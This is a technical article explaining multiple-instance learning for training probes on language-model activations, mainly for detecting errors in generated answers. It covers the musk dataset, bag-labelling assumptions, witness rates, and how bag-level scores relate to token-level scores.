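# Multiple-instance learning for probes on language model activations

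## Bags, instances and probes

Multiple-instance learning is a form of machine learning in which a classifier learns from groups of examples, and only the groups have labels. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as whether it is true, from the numbers a language model computes while processing the text. Multiple-instance learning can help with a practical difficulty in getting labels for probes.

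Suppose a language model writes a four-sentence answer about a bridge, and one sentence gives the wrong opening year. A reviewer marks the answer "contains an error". The only data available to train a probe to catch such errors in new answers is a few thousand answers marked this way, each with a single yes-or-no label that doesn't show where the error is.

### What a probe reads

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model runs to several thousand entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises every token's vector. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) gives the revision as

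$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + g\big(h_1^{(j-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(j-1)}\big)$$

where $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $j$, and $g$ is the layer's own computation. This vector is the token's activation at that layer. The inputs to $g$ stop at token $i$, so an activation can depend on earlier tokens and never on later ones. In the answer about the bridge, the activations of the first sentence are the same whether or not the third sentence gets the year right.

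At any one layer, a text yields a table of activations with one row per token. Whoever trains the probe picks the layer, usually by trying several. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model already computes these tables when it writes a reply, so a probe adds very little computation.

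The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each entry of an activation $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

A high score counts as a positive verdict, a low one as a negative. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trace the idea to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. Training in its ordinary form takes one vector and one label per example. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), the example is a sentence, the vector is the activation at its last token (generally the full stop), and the label $y$ is 1 or 0. A logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes the score into a probability $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, and training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

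$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term grows when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The second penalizes large weights to reduce overfitting. The language model stays fixed, and a fair test uses examples left out of training. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) follows both rules with a probe that again reads only the last token.

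### Two shortcuts

The reviewed answer about the bridge does not fit this recipe. It supplies one label and perhaps a hundred vectors.

A last-token probe avoids the mismatch by keeping only the final activation and discarding the other ninety-nine. The final activation is the only one that can depend on the whole text. *ReLope* (2026), on choosing which of several models should answer a question, reports that the last token was the strongest fixed position in a sweep over positions and layers. But the model builds that vector to produce its answer, and its training doesn't require the vector to record whether something forty tokens earlier was correct. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.1-70B did poorly at recovering the overall state of affairs described in a text from the activation at its final token. That experiment concerned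 the locations of objects, so it bears on truth only by analogy.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) list reliance on the last token among three flawed assumptions in research on truth probes. In "Boston is in the US." the claim becomes true or false at "US", but a last-token probe reads the full stop. When they ran last-token probes over every token of a statement and took the highest-scoring prediction, performance fell. Some of the probes gave confident predictions on words such as "the", "city" and "of", before the statement contained a claim.

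In *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025) compared fixed token positions with a detector that learns which tokens to use. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. For both models and both sets of questions they tested, the last token scored lower than the learned choice, by 0.007 to 0.030. They also report that fixed positions tend to do worse as answers lengthen, but their four settings support this only loosely. The gap was smallest where answers were shortest, at 10 tokens on average, but it was largest at 13.5 tokens, not at 17.5. All of these answers are far shorter than four sentences. On whole conversations, McKenzie and colleagues found that the last-token probe consistently performed poorly.

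The other shortcut keeps all hundred vectors and copies the answer's label to each. This is single-instance learning, which is ordinary supervised learning applied to data labelled only at the bag level. If a thousand faulty answers have a hundred tokens each, and the error in each is confined to two tokens, copying produces 100,000 positive labels, of which 98,000 are on tokens that contain no error. Some of these labels are more misleading than others. Tokens after the wrong year may carry some trace of it, because later activations draw on earlier ones. Earlier tokens cannot carry that trace, although they might hold signs that the model is uncertain.

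Copying a bag's label to every token in it causes errors even in short spans. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "born in 2002", in which perhaps only the final token, "02", is false. A probe trained to call "born" false because it is in the same span as "02" learns something useless.

Obeso and colleagues obtained finer labels by having Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark each name, date and citation in long answers as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with the marks in 84% of 50 cases. In a second check, they planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The procedure found 729 of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities left unchanged. Finer labels are therefore feasible, but they are expensive and noisy.

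### Bags

Multiple-instance learning leaves the label where the reviewer put it. The group that carries the label is a bag, and each member of the group, described by a vector, is an instance. A training example is then a pair

$$\big(\{x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n\},\; Y\big)$$

with $n$ instances and a single bag label $Y$, and $n$ may differ from one bag to the next. In the most common version a bag is positive when at least one of its instances is. The learner has to find out which instances deserve the label while it is still fitting the rule that would recognise them.

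For probes, the bag is usually one text and the instances are the activations at its tokens. Niu and colleagues treat a response as a bag, which is positive if it contains a hallucination (fabricated or incorrect content) and negative otherwise. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) trains its main probe on a bag of token vectors and, for the same statements, also uses two secondary probes that take only the final token as input. An instance can also be larger than a token. Work on text classification often treats a document as the bag and its sentences as the instances, which gives ten or twenty instances per bag, where a token-level bag might have hundreds.

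This problem is harder than ordinary label noise, for which machine learning has standard remedies. Maron and Lozano-Perez explain in *A Framework for Multiple-Instance Learning*, an early paper on the subject, that the difficulty arises because the ratio of negative to positive instances in a positive bag can be arbitrarily high. The standard remedies generally assume that most labels are right, but only 2% of the copied positive labels were right in the thousand faulty answers above.

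### The musk problem

The name and the formal setting come from chemistry. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, wanted to predict whether a molecule would work as a drug. A drug molecule acts by fitting into a cavity on a much larger molecule. A single molecule can take many shapes as some of its internal bonds rotate, and one or a few of those shapes may fit, but a laboratory test shows only whether the molecule worked. Their analogy is a locksmith who must infer the shape of the key to a supply room from the staff's key chains. Each chain holds a key that opens the door, but nobody will say which key it is, and the locksmith may not try the door.

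The data concern musk, a smell that human judges can report as present or absent. They include only compounds that at least two publications had judged, and only if all the judgements agreed. Each shape of a molecule is represented as a vector of 166 measurements, consisting of 162 distances from the centre to the surface along fixed rays and four numbers for the position of an oxygen atom. The first data set has 92 molecules with 476 shapes, about five each. The second has 102 molecules with 6,598 shapes, about 65 each, and shares 72 molecules with the first.

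Their best algorithm, iterated discrimination, looks for a box in this 166-dimensional space, defined by a lower and an upper bound on each measurement. It starts from a single shape and grows the smallest box it can that covers at least one shape of every musk molecule. It then keeps only the measurements that help exclude the non-musk shapes, uses those to choose again which shapes to cover, and repeats until the choice stops changing, which took two or three rounds on the first data set. Finally, it loosens the bounds so that new molecules have a chance of falling inside.

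On the second data set this reached 89.2% accuracy in cross-validation, that is, on molecules held out of training in turn. Accuracy flatters a method when one class is larger than the other, as here, where 63 of the 102 molecules are not musks. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) corrects for this by combining all four counts of right and wrong verdicts into one number, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing:

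$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ and $TN$ count the correct positive and negative predictions, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the misses. Dietterich and colleagues report these counts for each method, and the last column below is calculated from them.

| Method | Uses the bags? | Accuracy | Misses (of 39 musks) | False alarms (of 63 others) | MCC |
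|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated discrimination | Yes | 89.2% | 9 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Box around every shape of every musk | No | 72.6% | 5 | 23 | 0.50 |
| Neural network (backpropagation) | No | 67.7% | 23 | 10 | 0.28 |
| Always answer "not musk" | No | 61.8% | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision tree (C4.5) | No | 58.8% | 7 | 35 | 0.27 |

The decision tree is less accurate than a method that ignores the molecule, though its MCC shows that it learned something. Dietterich and colleagues attribute such failures to false positives. A single wrongly accepted shape makes the whole molecule count as a musk, and any of a molecule's 65 shapes could be wrongly accepted. This explanation fits the decision tree well but the neural network less well, since most of the network's errors on this data set were false negatives, and the researchers report great trouble getting it to train at all.

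The fairest comparison is between the two boxes, because both methods produce the same kind of rule and differ in whether they take the bags into account. Their scores differ by about 17 percentage points. On the first data set, with five shapes per molecule, they scored 92.4% and 80.4%, a difference of 12 points.

Some of the advantage probably comes from tuning. Maron and Lozano-Perez note that the parameters of iterated discrimination were chosen to maximise performance on the test molecules, and they treat its scores as an upper bound. For the second data set, the parameters came from the first, which shares most of its molecules. Their own bag-based method, which they did not tune, got 82.5% on the second data set, still well above the 72.6% of the box that ignored the bags. The benefit therefore looks real, but smaller than iterated discrimination's scores suggest. It does not carry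 over to every problem. The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier comparison in which ordinary supervised methods were in many cases the most competitive on data of this kind.

### From molecules to text

The correspondence with the reviewed answers is close:

| Musk problem | Probe problem |
|---|---|
| A molecule (the bag) | An answer or statement |
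| One shape of the molecule (an instance) | One token |
| 166 measurements of the shape | The activation at that token |
| The judges' verdict, "musk" or "not musk" | The reviewer's mark, "contains an error" or "no error" |
| The shape that fits the cavity | The token that makes the answer wrong |
| Bounds on the measurements | The weights $w$ and constant $b$ |

The match is imperfect in two respects. First, the shapes of a molecule are alternatives, each a complete description of the same object, while tokens are parts of a whole. Carbonneau and colleagues describe this as a recognised division among multiple-instance problems. Second, a part may mean little by itself. For example, "02" is an error only because of the name and verb before it. A token's activation partly makes up for this because it also depends on the preceding tokens.

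The same mixing causes the other difference, which is that it can be unclear which instances are positive. Each shape of a molecule contains no information about the others, and it either fits the cavity or does not. When a model has written a wrong year, the activations at the next several tokens may also contain signs of the error, and the strongest sign may not be at the year. A reviewer could therefore identify the wrong token and still not know which activation a probe should read.

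## The standard assumption and its alternatives

A mark such as "contains an error" can train a probe only if some rule connects the bag's label to its instances. Give each instance $x_i$ a hidden label $y_i$, equal to 1 if the instance is positive and 0 if it is negative. The standard assumption is then

$$Y = y_1 \lor y_2 \lor \dots \lor y_n = \max_i y_i$$

where $\lor$ means "or". One positive instance is enough to make a bag positive, and a bag is positive only if it contains one. Carbonneau and colleagues call the positive instances in a positive bag its witnesses. In the answer about the bridge, the sentence with the wrong year is the only witness.

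Dietterich and colleagues included this rule in their definition of multiple-instance learning. Foulds and Frank (2010) recount in *A review of multi-instance learning assumptions* that later researchers still grouped instances into bags but relaxed the rule, often without stating what replaced it. The original rule is still used for text. For example, *D-Score* (2026), which looks for hallucination in a model's activations, defines the task as identifying texts with at least one false or unsupported claim.

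### Why falsehood has to be the positive class

A negative bag label carries much more information than a positive one. If $Y = 0$, every $y_i$ is 0. If $Y = 1$, we know only that at least one $y_i$ is 1, which leaves $2^n - 1$ of the $2^n$ possible assignments. For an answer of four sentences, a negative label leaves one possibility out of 16 and a positive label leaves 15. A thousand error-free answers of a hundred tokens each therefore supply 100,000 correct instance labels, while a thousand faulty ones don't determine the label of any token.

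This asymmetry matters as soon as someone has to decide which class to call positive. Let $f_i = 1$ if sentence $i$ is false and 0 if it is true. Then

$$\text{contains a false sentence} = f_1 \lor \dots \lor f_n$$

$$\text{entirely true} = (1 - f_1) \land \dots \land (1 - f_n)$$

where $\land$ means "and". Each label is the negation of the other, so the choice may look like a matter of naming. But a learner that works under the standard assumption applies the "or" to whichever class has the name "positive". If that class is "true", the learner takes an answer to be true when at least one of its sentences is true, and takes every sentence of an untrue answer to be untrue. The answer about the bridge would then teach it, as a certainty, that three correct sentences are false.

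Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, note that the labels in ordinary classification can be swapped without causing problems, but the labels of bags cannot. In their medical example, one malignant cell is enough to diagnose cancer, but finding a healthy cell does not rule it out.

Truth can still be the positive class if the rule for combining instance labels changes to match. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) allows the bag's label to be any function of the instance labels, provided the learner knows that function in advance. With real-valued scores, "or" becomes the maximum and "and" becomes the minimum. A document counts as true only if every sentence is true, so a probe that scores each sentence for truth should use the lowest score for the document. Keeping the maximum after renaming the classes is a mistake,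 because one true sentence could then make the whole document count as true.

### Rules that need more than one instance

Some labels depend on more than a single witness. Cheplygina, Tax and Loog (2014) give a contrasting pair of examples in *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets*. A biomedical article is plausibly relevant to a gene function if one of its paragraphs is, so the standard assumption fits. The assumption fails when websites are labeled by topic, because most social websites have a page about security settings but don't belong in the category "security".

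Foulds and Frank's example is a photograph cut into segments, each of which is an instance. A desert has sand and no water, an ocean has water and no sand, and a beach has both:

$$\text{beach}(X) \iff (\exists x \in X: \text{sand}(x)) \land (\exists x \in X: \text{water}(x))$$

No segment is a witness for "beach", because sand also occurs in deserts and water in oceans. Weidmann, Frank and Pfahringer (2003), in *A Two-Level Learning Method for Generalized Multi-instance Problems*, placed rules of this sort in a hierarchy. Let $C$ be a set of required kinds of instance, such as sand and water, and let $\Delta(X, c)$ be the number of instances of kind $c$ in bag $X$. A bag is positive if and only if the condition holds for every $c$ in $C$:

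| Rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| Presence | $\Delta(X, c) \geq 1$ |
| Threshold | $\Delta(X, c) \geq t_c$ |
| Count | $t_c \leq \Delta(X, c) \leq z_c$ |

In terms of keys, the presence rule requires a key chain to open a door with several different locks, so it must hold a key to each. Under the threshold rule, the door has several copies of each lock that must be opened at once, so the chain needs enough keys of each type. For the count rule, Foulds and Frank add a jailer who won't open the door to anyone with too many keys of one type. Weidmann and colleagues illustrate this rule with a company that works well on a given day only if no department has too few or too many orders. The standard assumption is the presence rule with one required kind. The presence rule is a special case of the threshold rule, which is a special case of the count rule.

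When the more general assumption requires a positive bag to contain two or more kinds of instance, a negative label no longer means that the bag contains none of them. A desert, for example, is a negative example of a beach but is full of sand. Weidmann and colleagues conclude that methods that search for instances never found in negative bags are bound to fail on such problems.

Their alternative learns in two steps. It first copies each bag's label to all its instances and fits a decision tree to them, using the tree only to divide the space of instances into regions. It then counts how many of each bag's instances fall in each region and trains an ordinary classifier on those counts. They tested this on artificial bags of bit strings. A support vector machine for bags reached 91% to 96% accuracy when a positive bag had to contain one kind of string, but only 79% to 84% when it had to contain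 two. The two-step method reached 94% to 100% in both cases when it also discarded regions that did not help. Without discarding those regions, its accuracy on the two-kind problem fell to between 79% and 88% when each string had five or ten irrelevant bits. An activation has thousands of entries, so this is a concern for anyone who wants to learn the rule from the data along with the probe.

For text, a threshold usually concerns a single kind of instance, such as false claims. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of a traffic jam, where each car is a positive instance but one car doesn't make a jam. *Training image classifiers using Semi-Weak Label Data* (2021) describes such counting as a natural response to label noise, since one stray positive no longer determines the bag's label. The threshold can also be a share of the bag. In *Learning from Majority Label* (2025), a bag's label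 is the most common class among its instances. A share and a fixed number can give different labels when bags differ in size, since three false claims are 30% of a ten-claim answer but 3% of a hundred-claim one. Weidmann's hierarchy uses fixed numbers as thresholds, so it can represent a share only if all bags are the same size.

The term "collective assumption" has a narrow and a broad meaning. Foulds and Frank use it for one specific model, in which all instances contribute equally and the probability that bag $b$ is positive is the average over its instances:

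$$P(Y = 1 \mid b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i = 1 \mid x_i)$$

Averaging treats a bag as a sample from a larger population, and the label as a description of that population. It cannot reproduce the standard assumption. If two tokens in a hundred are certainly wrong and the rest certainly fine, the average is 0.02, even though the bag is positive under that assumption. Foulds and Frank also describe a weighted average that can come close to the standard assumption by giving positive instances large weights and all others weights near zero.

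Carbonneau and colleagues use the broad meaning, which covers every rule under which more than one instance determines the label, including the beach, traffic jam and averaging rules. In *Multiple Instance Learning for ECG Risk Stratification*, Shanmugam, Blalock and Guttag (2018) take the assumption to mean that patients at high risk of cardiac death have a higher percentage of worrying heartbeats than other patients, who may also have some. Even in high-risk patients, most beats look normal. They scored each stretch of heartbeats and averaged the top 20% of the scores. Averaging the top 10% or 50% instead made no significant difference, so the choice of cutoff may matter less than it seems, at least on this kind of data.

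Good results are weak evidence that a rule is correct. Foulds and Frank list several algorithms that do very well on the musk data without following the standard assumption, even though that assumption was adopted because of the musk problem. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a neural network follows the rule its designers intended.

### Witness rate

Two data sets can obey the same rule and differ greatly in difficulty. Much of the difference comes from the witness rate, which is the share of instances in positive bags that are positive:

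$$\theta = \frac{\text{positive instances in positive bags}}{\text{all instances in positive bags}}$$

The witness rate, the proportion of instances in a positive bag that are positive, depends partly on what counts as an instance. In faulty answers with two wrong tokens in a hundred, the rate is 2% if the instances are tokens. If the instances are sentences and one in four is wrong, the rate is 25%, although the answers and the errors are the same.

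*Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) expresses the contents of a positive bag as a mixture:

$$\tilde{P} = \theta P_+ + (1 - \theta) P_-$$

where $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of positive and negative instances. Under the standard assumption, negative bags contain nothing but samples from $P_-$, and comparing the two kinds of bag makes it possible to estimate $\theta$ without seeing any instance labels. The formula also shows why sparse bags, those with a low witness rate, are hard. If the average positive instance is $\mu_+$ and the average negative one is $\mu_-$, the average of everything in the positive bags differs from $\mu_-$ by only $\theta(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$. At 2%, that is one fiftieth of the distance between the classes.

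At the other extreme, when almost every instance in a positive bag is positive, Carbonneau and colleagues note that single-instance learning works with little loss in performance. They also warn that methods that take the witness rate as a parameter usually assume it is the same in every bag. That assumption is doubtful for text, where one answer may contain a single error and another may be entirely made up.

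### Neighbouring problems

Several other kinds of training data resemble labelled bags. For a document with twelve factual claims, they compare as follows:

| Problem | What the training data contain | What the classifier should label |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-instance learning, standard assumption | "At least one of the twelve claims is false" | New documents, sometimes new claims |
| Learning with noisy labels | A verdict on each claim, some of them wrong | New claims |
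| Learning from label proportions | "Three of the twelve claims are false" | New claims |
| Classifying sets as wholes | A verdict on the document, with no assumption that claims have verdicts | New documents |

Under one condition, bags reduce to noisy labels. Blum and Kalai, in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, proved that any class of rules learnable despite one-sided random noise is also learnable from bags whose instances are independent of one another. Suppose each of $r$ instances is positive with probability $p$, and a learner draws one instance at random from each bag and gives it the bag's label. Positive instances always get the right label. A negative instance gets the wrong one whenever any of its $r - 1$ companions is positive, which happens with probability

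$$1 - (1 - p)^{r-1}$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $r = 100$ this is 63%. The noise is heavy, but it affects all negative instances at the same rate, regardless of their content, and never affects positive ones. With enough bags, the two classes can therefore still be distinguished.

The independence assumption fails for text. Sabato and Tishby call it very limiting, because a bag usually describes one object with internal structure. Answers about obscure people probably contain more errors than answers about Paris. Harmless words about an obscure person's birthplace would then share bags with errors more often, so they would get more positive labels and come to look like errors. Carbonneau and colleagues describe the same danger for any negative instance that often appears alongside a positive one.

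Bag labels can also be noisy. If a reviewer overlooks the wrong year and marks the answer "no error", then under the standard assumption all hundred instances in the answer count as certain negatives, including the error.

In learning from label proportions, each bag comes with the share of its instances in each class. *Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints* (2026) calls this list of shares $\alpha$. Its entry for class $c$ is

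$$\alpha_c = \frac{m_c}{m}$$

where $m$ is the size of the bag and $m_c$ is how many of its instances belong to class $c$. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (2026) describes a common training method, which averages the classifier's predictions over the bag and pushes the average towards $\alpha$. Cheplygina and colleagues regard this as multiple-instance learning with the witness rate given, which should be easier. The gain is easy to calculate for the document with twelve claims. "At least one is false" leaves 4,095 possible assignments of true and false, and "exactly three are false" leaves 220. A fact-checker who has counted the false claims in each document should keep the counts, because reducing them to "contains an error" throws this information away.

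Classifying a set as a whole doesn't require its instances to have labels, even hidden ones. Cheplygina and colleagues give the example of molecules represented as clouds of atoms. No atom is active or inactive by itself, so the learner compares whole clouds. Many judgements about prose, such as whether an essay is well organised, are probably of this type. The term "set classification" refers to a different problem, in which all members of a set share one class, such as identifying a person from several photographs of their face.

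### Hard cases for text

The document with twelve claims shows how much can depend on the rule. Here it is under "any error" and under "at least 10% wrong", a rule that some researchers apply to long answers:

| False claims | Share | "Any error" | "At least 10% wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Negative | Negative |
| 1 | 8.3% | Positive | Negative |
| 2 | 16.7% | Positive | Positive |

The rules agree for documents of up to ten claims, where one error is already at least 10%, but can disagree for longer documents. They may disagree often. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports verdicts on 85,022 claims from language models, of which 5,540, or 6.5%, were hallucinated. If errors fell independently at that rate, 55% of twelve-claim documents would contain an error, but only 18% would be at least 10% wrong. Nearly half of the twelve-claim documents that pass the 10%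 rule would therefore contain a false claim. These figures are rough, since real errors are unlikely to be independent, but they show the problem with training a probe under the standard assumption on labels from the 10% rule. The training would treat many false claims as certain negatives.

The "any error" rule suits documents in which readers will rely on every claim, such as a list of drug doses, but it works poorly when the checker is unreliable. The automatic checker of Obeso and colleagues wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct entities in a test. At that rate, again assuming independence, 87% of entirely correct twelve-claim documents would be labeled "contains an error". The 10% rule would lower this to 59%, which is still too high to be useful, so the choice of threshold has to account for the checker's error rate.

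False claims also differ in kind. *DECK* (2026) gives the example of a biography that repeats a common misconception and invents some obscure dates. The standard assumption covers this case because either kind of falsehood is enough to flag the text. A presence rule that required both kinds would be wrong, because it would pass a biography whose only fault was the invented dates.

**Sentences that are faulty only together.** "The bridge's inspectors resigned in May. The bridge closed in June." Both sentences may be true, yet a reader will suspect a danger even if the bridge closed for repainting. Two contradictory sentences cannot both be true, but each may pass a separate check, for example if each was correct at a different date. The standard assumption fails in these cases if the instances are sentences judged one at a time, since neither sentence is a witness. A threshold on false sentences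 fails for the same reason. The presence rule fits if the two ingredients are known in advance, like sand and water, but it cannot express contradiction in general, because contradiction is a relation that can arise between any two sentences.

Changing the instances works better than changing the rule. If the bag holds every pair of sentences, a document is contradictory when at least one pair is, and the standard assumption applies again. However, positive instances can become sparse. Twelve sentences make 66 pairs, so one contradictory pair gives a witness rate of 1.5%. Cheplygina and colleagues make the general point that the definition of an instance determines which assumptions are reasonable. Activations may already contain some of this pairwise information, because those in a later sentence depend on the earlier one and could encode the contradiction. They can also preserve order,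 which a bag discards. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which treats each response as a bag of token activations, requires a scoring function that gives the same result for any token order.

Some sentences, such as "The bridge is beautiful", have no settled truth value, and some factual claims cannot be checked. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* classed 2,189 claims (2.6%) as unverifiable. The standard assumption can accommodate such sentences when falsehood is the positive class, because they belong to what Raff and Holt call the null class, whose members never count towards a positive label. Most single tokens, such as "the" and "of", also belong to this class.

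A text that contains nothing false is not necessarily entirely true, because it may contain opinions, which are neither true nor false. A negative label therefore means only that no sentence is false, and a probe trained on such labels learns to separate false sentences from all others. *D-Score* also counts unsupported claims as positive. Applying its definition to the 85,022 claims, with unverifiable claims treated as unsupported, would raise the number of positives from 5,540 to 7,729, more than a quarter of them unverifiable.

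Rules based on a share are more sensitive to which sentences are counted. If two of a document's twelve checkable claims are false, the share is 16.7%. If the document also contains twelve sentences of opinion and the share is taken over all sentences, it drops to 8.3% and the document passes the 10% rule. A share needs a stated denominator, and checkable claims are the sensible choice.

A document can lie by omission even when every sentence in it is true. For example, a seller might write that a bridge passed its inspection in March and leave out that it failed another in June. This document has no witness, meaning no positive instance, so the standard, presence and threshold rules all fail, because each makes a bag positive for something it contains. Under the standard assumption, a learner that receives the document as a positive bag must treat at least one of its true sentences as positive.

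The count rule can express this case because its upper limit can be zero, which, as Foulds and Frank point out, means that a positive bag must not contain any instance of a given kind. Under this rule, the document is deceptive if it has at least one sentence about inspections and no sentence that reports the failure in June. Raff and Holt say that any model that treats the absence of an instance as evidence for a positive label violates the assumptions of multiple-instance learning. Their claim holds for tumours and for every rule in the hierarchy except the count rule.

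When the omission is a single known fact, a simpler method is to train a detector for its disclosure and treat the documents it marks negative as suspect. "Mentions the failed inspection" obeys the standard assumption because one sentence is enough to make a document positive. Neither method helps when nobody knows in advance which fact is missing, because the label then depends on what the writer knew, and no rule over the sentences can recover it. If the writer is a language model, its activations might contain traces of the withheld fact, and some tokens could then be witnesses, but only an experiment could show this.

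## What bag labels can teach about single instances

People who train a probe on reviewed answers may want to know whether each new answer (a bag) contains an error, and also where the error is among its tokens (the instances). A single rule can give both judgements by scoring every token, flagging those above a threshold, and flagging the answer if it contains a flagged token. However, a rule can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other. *Instance-level accuracy versus bag-level accuracy in multi-instance learning* notes that the original problem was to learn a classifier for instances, but that later work often took it to mean learning a classifier for bags.

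### Two tasks, two scores

Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the instances in every negative bag. It classifies 99% of those instances correctly but gets every negative bag wrong, because each bag contains at least one flagged instance.

A probe can flag most positive bags while missing most of the positive instances in them. Suppose each faulty answer has ten wrong tokens, and a probe flags each one with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It misses 70% of the wrong tokens on average, but the chance that it misses all ten in an answer is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, so it flags about 97% of the faulty answers. That is good enough for deciding which answers to recheck, but the probe would leave most of the errors in them unmarked.

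Cheplygina and colleagues conclude that the best bag classifier is often not the best instance classifier, and vice versa. The two examples suggest that this happens because one false alarm is enough to misclassify a negative bag, and one hit is enough to classify a positive bag correctly. Training for accuracy on bags therefore rewards a rule that flags only the most obvious witnesses.

Jang and Kwon, in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, measured the gap on artificial bags of handwritten digits, where they knew the label of every instance. These are the AUROC scores for five of the neural networks they trained on bag labels:

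| Network | AUROC on bags | AUROC on instances |
|---|---|---|
| TransMIL | 0.962 | 0.537 |
| SA-AbMILP | 0.955 | 0.546 |
| Attention MIL | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| Conjunctive MIL | 0.946 | 0.952 |
| Additive MIL | 0.918 | 0.809 |

The network with the highest score on bags was close to chance on instances. TransMIL and SA-AbMILP repeatedly mix information between instances before they make a prediction, while Conjunctive MIL scores each instance from its own vector and then takes a weighted sum. Jang and Kwon built the data so that the bags would be learnable, so the size of the gap may differ on other problems. But the result means that a high score on bags alone is not evidence that the instance scores are good.

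### The effect of length

Under the standard assumption, a negative bag gets the right verdict only if all its instances stay below the threshold. If each negative instance crosses it independently with probability $p$, all $n$ stay below with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of a false alarm on the bag is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| False alarms per instance | $n = 10$ | $n = 100$ | $n = 1{,}000$ |
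|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.01$ | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| $p = 0.001$ | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| $p = 0.0001$ | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a text is ten times longer, the false-alarm rate per token must be about ten times lower to keep the same false-alarm rate per text. To flag at most 5% of error-free hundred-token answers, a probe can wrongly flag only about one token in 1,950.

The formula assumes that false alarms are independent. Doran and Ray (2016) prove in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* that, even without this assumption, the error rate on bags is at most the error rate on instances multiplied by the size of the largest bag. For hundred-token answers and a 1% error rate, this limit is 100%, and the example from Carbonneau and colleagues reaches it by putting one false alarm in every bag. If the same false alarms instead filled 1% of the bags completely, only 1% of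 the bags would be wrong. The same token accuracy can therefore produce false alarms on anywhere from 1% to 100% of error-free answers.

False alarms in text probably cluster, because neighbouring activations depend on mostly the same preceding tokens. The formula would then overstate the problem, but the false-alarm rate per token still does not determine the rate per conversation, so anyone who monitors long conversations has to measure the rate on whole conversations.

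### What independence makes possible

Learning theory studies how much data a learner needs to find a good rule. The usual standard is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A class of rules is PAC-learnable if some algorithm can find a rule with an error rate below any chosen $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, whatever distribution the examples come from. The number of examples it needs may grow only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

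When the instances are independent, learning from bags is only a little harder by this standard than learning from labeled instances, because Blum and Kalai's reduction lets any learner that tolerates one-sided noise work from bags. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) point out that every problem then known to be efficiently PAC-learnable was also known to be efficiently learnable with one-sided random noise, although nobody had proved that this is always true.

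An algorithm for learning boxes like those in the musk problem makes it easier to see how bag labels can reveal facts about instances. Auer (1998), in *On Learning from Ambiguous Information*, starts from the share $a$ of all instances that are negative. A bag of $r$ independent instances is negative with probability $q = a^r$, so the learner can count the negative bags to estimate $q$ and then compute $a = q^{1/r}$. For any feature an instance may have,

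$$P(\text{positive and has feature}) = P(\text{has feature}) - a \cdot P(\text{has feature} \mid \text{negative})$$

The learner can estimate both terms on the right, the first from all the instances and the second from the instances in negative bags.

Suppose that 36.6% of a collection of hundred-token answers are free of errors. Then $a = 0.366^{1/100} = 0.99$, so 1% of the tokens are wrong. Suppose also that some feature occurs in 3% of all tokens and in 2.02% of the tokens in error-free answers. The formula gives $0.03 - 0.99 \times 0.0202 \approx 0.01$, so we can work out, without labeling individual tokens, that 1% of all tokens are wrong and have the feature. Since only 1% of all tokens are wrong, every wrong token has the feature.

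The calculation makes two independence assumptions. The first is that errors occur independently of each other. Suppose 1% of tokens are wrong, but the errors come in groups of ten, in a tenth of the 100-token answers. Then 90% of the answers are free of errors, and the formula gives $a = 0.9^{1/100} \approx 0.999$, which puts the share of wrong tokens at 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure. The second assumption is that harmless tokens are similar in answers with and without errors, which is false if the faulty answers are mostly about obscure people.

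### Bags with any internal structure

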